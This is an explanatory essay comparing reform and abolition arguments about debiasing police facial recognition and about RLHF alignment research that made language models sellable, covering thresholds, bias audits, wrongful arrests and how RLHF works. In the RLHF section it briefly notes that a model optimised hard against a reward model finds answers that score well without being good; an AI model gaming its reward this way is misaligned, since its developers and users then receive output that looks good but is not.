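# Whether making a risky AI system work better makes it more dangerous: facial recognition and AI alignment

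## Face recognition, language-model training, and the split between reform and abolition

Some opponents of facial recognition argue that if a system mistakes fewer Black women for wanted criminals, police can use it on more people with fewer objections. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI argue that training language models to be helpful and polite made them sellable, and that the sales brought more powerful models sooner. Both complaints are about repair, meaning any work that makes a risky AI system err less or do more of what its operator wants. Both also assume that the repair works. If corrected software still misidentified people at the old rate, or if trained chatbots still rambled, these critics would have much less to worry about.

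### How a computer recognises a face

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, divides facial recognition into three steps. Software first detects whether an image contains a face. It then extracts the face's distinguishing features and turns them into a mathematical representation called a template. Finally, it compares that template with those of known faces and gives each pair a similarity score.

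Face recognition systems learn distinguishing features from photographs rather than from rules written by hand. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains, developers train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on tens of millions of adjustable numbers, on pairs of photographs. Training adjusts these numbers to raise the similarity score for photographs of the same person and lower it for photographs of different people. The finished network also works on people who don't appear in the training data, but it works less well on groups with few examples there, because it had little from which to learn what distinguishes their members. Debiasing, which means changing the data, the model or its settings to make error rates more similar across groups, therefore often begins with the training photographs.

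The phrase "facial recognition" is also used for classification programs, which estimate a person's sex, age or race without identifying anyone. *Gender Shades*, an influential 2018 study of bias, examined programs of this kind. Verification compares one face with one other, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches for one face among many. The US standards institute, NIST, separated its tests of face analysis from its tests of recognition only in 2023. Fixing a classification program so that it guesses gender equally well for everybody does not make it any better at picking a suspect out of a million mugshots.

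Police mostly want facial recognition for identifying people, and they use it in two ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist in real time. Retrospective facial recognition searches a photo database for the person in a stored image, such as a still from a shop's security camera.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is how high a similarity score must be to count as a match. A false positive is a match with the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to match the right one. The Federation of American Scientists recounts the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Police had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the software returned him as a possible match.

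The same face recognition product can perform very differently depending on its match threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union ran members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80%, and the software matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them, producing 10 false alerts. If the police lower the match threshold, the system will find more of the wanted people who walk by, but it will also wrongly flag more people. The wanted people are easier to find because a blurred or half-turned face can then score high enough to count as a match.

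*Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the College of Policing's official guidance for British police forces, defines the two quantities. The true recognition rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that correctly set off an alert, and the false alert rate is the share of all passers-by who wrongly set one off. The guidance puts the acceptable false alert rate at no more than 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios and warns forces against pursuing a higher true recognition rate in ways that worsen the false alert rate.

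The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) provides real measurements of the trade-off. In 2022, about 400 people from extras agencies and the police cadets walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later used the Corsight software to compare the footage with about 180,000 custody photographs. It then estimated the results for a watchlist of 18,000, which is closer to the size police might use. The last column below applies the laboratory's rates to a crowd of 100,000.

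| Threshold | Listed people found | False alert rate | False alerts per 100,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | about 18 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | about 53 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | about 120 |

If 100 people on the list were in that crowd, lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 would find about seven more of them and produce about 115 more false alerts. Engineers can't settle whether that trade is worthwhile, because it depends on what the seven have done and what officers do to the people wrongly flagged. The figures are also rough, despite the decimal places, because the whole test produced only 48 false alerts at threshold 45 and two at threshold 60.

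The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra face is one more that a passer-by might happen to resemble. As long as false alerts are rare, their rate grows in proportion to the list, so a list ten times as long produces ten times as many. A false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces implies an error in only about one comparison in 100 million, but that still produces a small, steady number of false alerts on a busy shopping street.

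The threshold also affects bias. At 55, the laboratory saw only seven false alerts, from three people, which is too few to compare groups. At 40, against the full 180,000 photographs, the software falsely flagged Black women on 10.24% of their passes and White women on 0.24%. Scaled down to an 18,000-face list, the rate for Black women would still be about 1 in 100, ten times the College of Policing's ceiling. Raising the threshold is therefore a form of debiasing, even though it leaves the training data unchanged, and lowering it again reverses the effect.

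Even when a system has a low false alert rate, most of its alerts can be wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, or about one in 250,000. British Transport Police had a slightly lower rate at London railway stations, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces. But according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), that was the only alert. The number of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past, and in most crowds there are very few.

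The total number of errors also depends on how many people the police scan. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a more accurate system may be used more widely and so make more mistakes than its predecessor. In the invented example, halving the false alert rate while scanning four times as many people turns 10 false alerts into 20.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Language models are first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed a model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and computer code, and adjust it to assign a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued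 the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A model that had only been pretrained named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The first part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. People write prompts and good answers to them, and developers train the model to reproduce the answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, needed only about 10,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining text.

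Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which exists because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people building a special rocket and coming home safely. Nearly everyone can tell that the second suits a six-year-old better, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for that judgement.

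Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict the human choices according to the rule

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

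The language model then writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after fine-tuning, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained hard enough to maximise the reward will find answers that score well without being good.

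RLHF counts as alignment work because it trains a model directly on evidence of what people want, and alignment is work meant to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method on Atari games and presented it as a step towards safe AI, arguing that goals written by hand tend to be slightly, and sometimes dangerously, wrong. RLHF is also product development, because a rater's preference for a clear, honest answer over a muddled one is useful both for safety research and for selling the product. According to Lambert, RLHF gave ChatGPT direct answers and a better style, and made it a product that people could use every day.

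It is less clear how much the method adds to a model's capabilities, meaning what the model can do regardless of what people use it for. According to Lambert, pretraining sets the limit on a model's abilities, and the later stages bring out abilities it already has. If so, the early forms of RLHF had little effect on what a model could do in principle but a large effect on what an ordinary customer could get out of it. The critics worry about the second effect. Much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, and developers have shifted their effort towards tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Lambert leaves open whether this newer training teaches abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

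### Reformists, abolitionists and the reform in between

Reformists want to correct and regulate a risky technology while people go on using it. Abolitionists want to ban the technology or some uses of it, or to stop it being built, however well it works. The Federation of American Scientists takes a reformist position on face recognition. It recommends better data, independent evaluation and strict rules for operators, but leaves mass surveillance, the abolitionists' starting point, outside the scope of its report. Campaigners often make both kinds of argument. Big Brother Watch called the railway-station figures laughable and also objected to intrusive identity checks on innocent people, an objection that, unlike the first, would still apply to a more accurate system.

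The terms "reform" and "abolition" come from arguments about prisons and police, where some activists turned to abolition after reform disappointed them. Rachel Herzing, a co-founder of the American prison-abolitionist organisation Critical Resistance, told a Los Angeles audience in 2014 that she and others had once thought "if we improved policing we could escape its violence". *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* opens with this remark.

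The worry that improvement props up a bad system is older still. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) traces one answer to Gorz, an Austrian-French socialist who published *A Strategy for Labor* in 1964. Gorz was arguing with leftists in France who rejected improvements in workers' conditions because they feared making capitalism more bearable. He granted that the system could absorb any single victory, but he thought that refusing all of them meant waiting for a revolution that showed no sign of coming. He proposed instead to fight for "non-reformist reforms", changes that alter who holds power and so make the next change easier to win. In his view, whether a demand qualified depended on how it would be carried out. A plan for 500,000 homes would qualify if it took land from its owners and built the homes as a public service, but not if it merely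 paid private developers.

Prison abolitionists made the idea stricter. Akbar, in *A Horizon Beyond Legalism*, quotes the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who in 2007 asked for changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control". A non-reformist reform in this sense shrinks an institution without strengthening it. Critical Resistance applies the distinction in a chart, *Reformist reforms vs abolitionist steps in policing*, which lists body cameras as a reformist reform. Critical Resistance (2022) objects that the cameras, though they look like a check on officers, give the police another surveillance tool and a reason for a bigger budget.

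Even supporters of the idea of "non-reformist reform" admit that it is vague. Akbar imagines a campaign to cut a police budget by five per cent, in which one group sees a first step towards having no police and another hopes to restore the force's legitimacy. The same cut is non-reformist for the first group and reformist for the second. The law review article *Reforming Abolition* argues that the term merely replaces one elusive term with another, and that activists who insist on it reject changes that would help people who are suffering now. The second objection is more serious, since a man in Gatlin's position has good reason to want better matching whatever it does for the police budget. The vagueness matters less, because it is often possible to tell whether a change adds to an agency's money, equipment or powers, even when nobody can tell where it will eventually lead. A law that limits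 whom the police may put on a watchlist reduces their power, while retraining a face recognition system on more varied photographs does not. In AI development, RLHF makes a model more useful to the company that owns it, while a legal ceiling on the size of models would restrict what the company may build.

People in this debate fall roughly into two camps, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics includes computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and civil-rights campaigners who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. AI safety includes machine-learning researchers, philosophers and policy analysts, many of them employed by AI companies, who mainly fear that more capable systems will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Many people belong to both camps or dislike both labels. Each camp has reformists and abolitionists. In AI ethics,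 some people audit and debias face recognition while others campaign to outlaw it. In AI safety, some do alignment research inside the leading companies while others want those companies to stop building more powerful models.

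## The dispute over correcting facial recognition

Reformists and abolitionists base their arguments about facial recognition on the same few tests. Reformists think the tests show that public criticism can make companies correct biased software within months. Abolitionists mostly accept this, but they worry that once companies correct the errors, people who objected only to the errors will have no objection left, and the police will still have the software.

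### The audits

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, writes on the lab's *Gender Shades* page that a program detected a lighter-skinned friend's face but detected hers only when she put on a white mask. She later tried her profile picture on several demonstration programs. Two found no face, and two others got her gender wrong. These failures made her want to know whether the problem was specific to her features or whether other people would get similar results.

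The photograph collections that researchers then used to test facial analysis programs could hide failures on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two of these collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first, so a program could fail on every one of them and still score above 95%.

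They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). All six parliaments had an unusually high share of women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on a scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different.

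In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, each of which guessed whether a face was male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%. The table shows the errors for the groups at the two extremes. Its last column gives the gap that Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found when they repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

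| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the 2017 results, since some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the Nordic ones. They found the same pattern in South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin ranged from very light to very dark. Among the South Africans, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go together with face shapes, or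 with ways of looking male or female, that were rare in the training photographs, so skin colour itself may not be the cause.

By the time of the re-audit, all three original companies had released new versions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Making face recognition less biased doesn't make it less scary* (2019), Microsoft had reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women to below 2%, and Buolamwini concluded that holding the makers accountable requires outside audits. It is harder to say how much the first audit contributed to the improvements. In a reply quoted on the MIT Media Lab page, IBM said it had already been working on a more accurate version for nine months. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they had been improving at the same rate without being named. But in 2018 they performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier,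 which is consistent with the view that naming companies makes them improve faster.

The measured error rate of IBM's new version also depended on which guesses were counted. IBM reported a rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only guesses in which its program was at least 99% confident. The re-audit found a rate of about 17%.

These products all guessed people's gender rather than identifying them, but recognition software turned out to be biased too. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that, when comparing two photographs, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. So *Gender Shades* pointed towards a real problem in police software, but Microsoft's improvement at guessing the parliamentarians' gender is no evidence that anyone solved it.

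Even within face classification, the improvements did not extend far beyond the companies and tasks that had been audited. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four combinations of sex and lighter or darker skin. Auditors had already publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai, over gender classification. In guessing gender, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. In guessing age, which no one had audited, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of more than 29 points, and their products again did worst on darker-skinned women.

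Raji and colleagues read this as a sign that companies may fix only what an audit has exposed. The age result is weaker evidence than the gender result. Eighty people is a small sample, and the lighter-skinned women averaged 32 years old while the darker-skinned women averaged 37, so the products may have done worse partly because the faces were older. The difference in gender classification between Clarifai and the two audited companies has no obvious explanation of that kind.

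### The case for refusing the repair

Six months before *Gender Shades* appeared, a Brooklyn programmer named Nabil Hassein argued against the lesson many readers would take from it. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) describes hearing Buolamwini talk about the white mask and sympathising with her. He knew from his own work how bias gets into code. But he was a police and prison abolitionist, and he asked whose interests a machine would serve if it could reliably identify Black people. Georgetown University researchers had found that police face databases covered half of American adults, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein saw no prospect of the police ever using such a tool on themselves, and he concluded that Black people had nothing to gain from becoming easier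 for it to identify.

Hassein's argument depends on what people are being included in. He recalls that manufacturers first designed colour film for light skin and later corrected it, mainly because furniture makers and chocolate sellers wanted their browns to show up properly. The correction still did dark-skinned people some good, because they wanted decent photographs of themselves, whereas hardly anyone wants a good photograph of themselves in a suspect database. Hassein's objection has much less force against fixing a phone that fails to unlock for its Black owner, since that correction, like the film's, gives the owner something they want.

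The essay's suggestion that Black people might gain some temporary advantage from being hard for the state's cameras to make out has held up badly. They could benefit when the software fails to detect a face or misses someone on a list. But police software also matches people to the wrong person, and at a low threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test it did so far more often with Black women than with White women. This kind of error does not protect an innocent woman. Hassein's practical demand, a ban on police use of the technology, survives this objection because it would protect her too.

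A different argument for refusal concerns political strategy. *The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software* (Walsh, 2022) warns people who want strict limits on facial recognition not to rest their case on bias. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, wants such limits himself. Engineers are slowly removing the bias by using more representative photographs and by training programs more often on the rarer ones. Walsh expects the software to overtake people, who differ widely in how well they recognise faces and tend to do worse with faces of other races. He thinks that government agencies will then be morally obliged to use it because it makes fewer mistakes, and a campaigner who had objected only to bias would have to agree.

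Walsh's "morally obliged" is too strong, as his own example shows. In 2018 Chinese police used facial recognition to pick out a wanted man in a concert crowd of 60,000, which Walsh notes human eyes cannot do. If no officer was going to check 60,000 faces, the software made a new kind of search possible rather than replacing an error-prone human check. Its lower error rate is a good reason to prefer it to a person for searches police would carry out anyway, but it does not justify starting to search crowds.

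Other opponents had taken this position earlier. When San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology, AI Now Institute's *San Francisco banned facial recognition tech. Here's why other cities should too* (2019) drew attention to the institute's view that even fully debiased software would not necessarily stop harming people. An Australian argument for a moratorium, published in The Conversation, supports this position with a claim about freedom. A government that can follow everyone's movements has made its citizens less free even if it never uses that power against them, because freedom requires that others be unable to interfere, not just unlikely to. People who think freedom means only that no one actually interferes will find this less persuasive, but they still have to consider what a later government might do with the cameras.

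Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Gerchick and Cagle (2024) describe how good test results lead to wider use. *When it Comes to Facial Recognition* reports that vendors advertise their NIST scores to police departments, and that legislators have proposed letting police use any system above a set score. Gerchick and Cagle argue that these scores do not measure what they seem to, which is their reply to the answer a reformist could give, that a demanding score is better than none. If a law required a true positive rate of 98%, a system could meet it in NIST's test by including the right person anywhere in the list of results in 98% of searches. Police can set that list to include hundreds of names, from which an officer then has to choose one. The true positive rate also leaves out false positives. One algorithm from the Japanese company NEC passed 98% in some tests, but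 in others it falsely matched Black men more than three times as often as white men.

Legislators could also set legal standards for false positives for each group. Gerchick and Cagle doubt that this would be enough, because no laboratory has the database that a particular police force searches or the blurred pictures that its officers submit. They would oppose even a perfect system, because it could be used to track people to a protest or to the doctor. These objections are independent, so even someone who trusts the police with a perfect system should want to know that a 98% score doesn't mean the system is perfect.

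#### Whose faces fix the software

Debiasing can do harm, because it usually means collecting more photographs of the people missing from the data. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million annotated faces with measurements such as the width of the face and the distance between the eyes. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, under licences that allowed others to reuse them. But as Raji and colleagues point out, neither the people who uploaded the pictures nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. An investigation by The Intercept, cited by MIT Technology Review, found that IBM had also worked with New York's police on software to identify people's ethnicity, and that the police had tried it on public cameras without telling residents.

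Elsewhere, collectors sought faces from people with little power to refuse. A start-up made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for images of millions of citizens' faces. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, people gathering facial scans paid homeless Black people in Los Angeles and Atlanta with $5 Starbucks gift cards. The essay calls this "predatory inclusion", the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's phrase for bringing people into a programme that harms them more than it helps.

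The groups that a balanced benchmark is meant to protect give up the most privacy for it, partly because they are underrepresented in the source images. The celebrity collection that Raji and colleagues drew on was about 82% white and 7% Black. Taking equal numbers from each group in such a pool means taking a larger share of the Black people in it. In their benchmark, an image from the Black group was twice as likely to be included as one from the white group.

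This objection applies to a common method of debiasing, but not to others. In the same week as IBM's release, researchers at MIT published a training method that needs no new faces. During training, the program identifies which kinds of face are rare in its data and trains on them more. The method narrowed but did not close the largest accuracy gap the researchers measured, which was between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men.

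#### Bias as a distraction

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made the broadest complaint in a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that the bias was real but objected that computer scientists had turned it into a technical puzzle, and that people who worked on the puzzle stopped asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They thought the result was perverse for facial recognition, because equalising the data enlists well-meaning researchers in perfecting a surveillance tool. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Powles named five such distractions, including debates about trolley problems that never mention Google, Apple, Facebook or Amazon.

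By the end of 2019 this had become a recognisable movement. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported that the law professor Frank Pasquale had described a new wave of work on algorithms that looked past technical fixes to economic and social inequality. It also reported the linguist Emily Bender's view that researchers should leave some technical work undone. Meredith Whittaker, a co-author of that year's AI Now Institute report, wanted researchers to ask who gains from a system and who decides what it is for. Her co-author Kate Crawford gave examples of systems that people should abandon instead of fixing, such as programs that supposedly detect criminality from a face.

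Crawford's examples are easier to argue against than facial recognition. Correcting a program meant to detect criminality in a face makes no sense, because there is no right answer for it to get closer to. Facial recognition can be corrected, since two photographs either show the same person or don't. Opponents can therefore reject the first kind of program as pseudoscience, but their case against facial recognition has to rest on what police do with a correct answer.

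The historical evidence is mixed on whether work on bias displaced the larger question of whether facial recognition should be used at all. Some of the researchers who measured the bias later called for the police to stop using the technology.

### The case for correcting it

A person jailed over a false match cannot wait for an abolitionist campaign to succeed. In July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million. Her central allegation is that the police treated a facial recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts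 lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

Several such cases have come from Jacksonville, Florida. Police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. They asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to run a search on security footage, and the software returned Robert Dillon as a match. Dillon is a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. News4JAX (2026) reports that police described the result as a "93% match". A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded his car near the scene, and he says he had never been to the town. Police still arrested him, nine months after the incident, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

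Prosecutors have named a second man, Richardson, whom the sheriff's system wrongly helped make a suspect. He told Action News Jax that he had spent more than 50 days in jail. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated the arrest of a 38-year-old Jacksonville man she calls Nick. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court kept him apart from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to erase the case from the records, but a police report survived.

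Dillon's lawyers count more than two dozen wrongful arrests nationwide since 2019, while Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts his as the fifteenth. Both totals can include only cases that came to light, so they miss defendants who plead guilty to get out of jail or never learn that police ran a face search. Errors also fall unevenly across groups. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a year-long investigation of American police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to face searches. If a group has both a higher error rate per search and more searches, the two disadvantages multiply.

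A reformist would answer Hassein by pointing to these people. They were already in the database, without having been asked, and a better search might not have picked them out. Abolitionists can also cite them. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, looked at the Jacksonville cases and told Action News Jax that the technology was too dangerous for police to use at all.

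#### What kind of correction would have helped

The details of the cases support some reforms more than others. In Dillon's case, the picture was a low-resolution still, taken at an angle, with the face in shadow. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) includes the complaint that nothing in the system stopped officers from submitting a picture that bad. A program that refused to search with such an image would have helped. More varied training photographs might not have helped much, since training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

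The "93%" also misled people, because a similarity score isn't the chance that two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. If he wasn't, the best match was certain to be wrong.

The line-up compounded the error. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), written on Dillon's behalf, lists the line-up among the defects in the warrant application because the false match had tainted it. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* explains that software returns a false match because that person looks like the suspect, so a witness who is shown the photograph is likely to pick it. The witness's choice therefore mostly repeats the software's evidence rather than adding to it. Greater accuracy would not fix this problem and might make it worse. A better program searching a bigger database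 should return false matches less often, but the innocent people it did return would look more like the culprit, and witnesses would be more confident in identifying them.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the software that Jacksonville uses, blames the officer. "Facial recognition results are never matches," it told reporters, adding that an independent investigation must come before any arrest. Police departments often have such a rule. The department in Florence, Kentucky, had one when a detective there had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. According to Osorio's complaint, the policy let officers use the software to find leads but never to establish identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

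Osorio's case did produce a correction with some legal force. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from being sued personally. The risk of having to pay damages gives a detective a reason to check an alibi, which a policy manual never did. Such a ruling restricts the police without changing the software, so the abolitionists' complaint about repair hardly applies to it. The arrests are strong evidence for correcting how police use facial recognition but much weaker evidence for debiasing, because in most of these cases officers had, or could easily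 have got, information that would have cleared the suspect.

#### Audits and the campaigns for bans

Reformists also reply that measuring errors has helped the people who want the technology gone. The ACLU tested Amazon's software on members of Congress in the same year as *Gender Shades*, and the software was less accurate for members of colour. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans in 2019, and Raji and colleagues found that several legislative proposals at the time referred explicitly to the audits.

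In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, three of the audited companies pulled back from selling facial recognition to police within days of one another. IBM announced that it would no longer sell or develop the technology at all. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress had regulated the technology. IBM had halved its error gap and Microsoft had almost closed its own, yet both gave up police customers, so repairing a product does not always entrench it.

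The sequence doesn't prove that the audits caused the withdrawals. IBM's announcement came more than two years after *Gender Shades* and directly after the protests. Perhaps the audits had given people a well-known, easily stated complaint to use when the protests made companies anxious about their dealings with police. The withdrawals were also narrower than the headlines implied, and police in Jacksonville could carry on as before. Biometric Update reports that the search that led them to Dillon used algorithms from Idemia, a specialist biometrics company that was not among the three.

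Bad publicity also led some companies to restrict access to their facial recognition software. In September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the re-audit. Raji and colleagues observe that both moves kept some developers from using a flawed product. The moves also made it harder for outsiders to test software that large customers might still be using.

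#### Software or an officer's judgement

Jane Bambauer, an American law professor, defends police use of facial recognition as a lesser evil than relying on witnesses' memories and officers' discretion about whom to stop. Suppose a robbery victim describes a tall man in his twenties. Officers might stop a dozen young men who fit the description, and in many cities most of them would be Black. A facial recognition search that correctly identified one of them as the robber would spare the other eleven from being stopped.

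Walsh's remarks on how poorly people recognise faces support her, and he mentions a benefit that even opponents find hard to dismiss. In 2018 police in New Delhi used facial recognition in orphanages and reunited nearly 3,000 children with their parents. The count of wrongful arrests is also one-sided evidence, because there is no matching count of innocent people who stayed out of jail because the software identified someone else.

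The article in The Conversation answers that human surveillance is biased, but that adding software to existing cameras lets police track people from one site to the next, which human prejudice alone could not do. This is a good answer where police scan crowds, but a weaker one where they search for one suspect in one recorded crime, a use the same article counts as helpful. What happened in Jacksonville is a bigger problem for Bambauer's argument. There, the software chose the face that police then showed to an unreliable witness, and an officer used discretion to decide what to do next. Her argument depends on police using the tool instead of worse methods, but in the arrests that have reached the courts, they used both.

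### The auditors' own doubts

The researchers who ran the audits always had concerns beyond improving the technology. On her project page, Buolamwini answers the question of whether she aims to improve it by first warning that authoritarian governments, personal enemies and aggressive marketers could abuse even a flawless version. She wanted police to avoid any system without a public audit of its performance on different groups. She also wanted citizens to decide whether their town should have such a system at all, and police to publish reports on whether it had made anyone safer. A year later she described the danger more sharply to MIT Technology Review: "Without algorithmic justice, algorithmic accuracy/technical fairness can create AI tools that are weaponized."

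Raji's view changed more. In the Radical AI podcast episode *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*, she recalled that she had long thought a system was good enough if it worked. Then she joined an engineering team, saw how people built the products, and found datasets with hardly any faces like hers. By 2020 she was arguing, as Biometric Update reported, that facial recognition needed ethical standards as well as technical ones and that nobody should use it until they existed, except for harmless uses such as Snapchat filters. That June the radio programme Science Friday invited her and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin to discuss why some people thought certain technologies too harmful to reform.

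*Saving Face* turns these doubts into a criticism of auditing. Gender classification, the task that companies had hurried to fix, can do harm whether its answers are right or wrong, since it sorts everyone into two sexes and excludes people who fit neither. An audit that reports equal error rates may make such a task look respectable. An audit also measures only outcomes, so it would miss, for instance, where a company got its photographs. And once the auditors publish their benchmark so that others can check it, a company can train its program on those pictures and pass the next test without the program becoming more accurate for anyone else.

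Raji and colleagues conclude that a bad result on a test of this kind can justify delaying or stopping a system, but a good result cannot justify using one, because the test doesn't measure whether the use is acceptable or whether the software would fail on some other group or task. They call their own benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". Under this rule, a city could use audits against a vendor without promising to buy from whoever passes. But the rule is hard to keep to in politics, because a legislator who tells a company that its error rate is too high will soon have to say what rate would be low enough. The bills that Gerchick and Cagle object to specify such a rate.

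## The dispute over alignment research that makes models usable

Police already owned facial recognition when auditors began to measure its bias, so anyone who corrected the bias was improving a product that had customers. Some critics judge alignment research more harshly because they believe language models had no mass market until alignment researchers trained them to give polite, useful answers. In these critics' view, people who feared powerful AI therefore helped finance more of it.

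Most of the argument concerns RLHF. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and he published a defence of that work in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success.

### How a safety method could pay for danger

The critics begin by arguing that a model fresh from pretraining is hard to sell to the general public. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, as the one in Lambert's example did when it moved on from the president to the governor of Florida. Programmers can work with that, and OpenAI was selling them access to its models before ChatGPT existed. Most ordinary customers can't, and a company that lets them try risks its reputation, because a chatbot without further training is often offensive.

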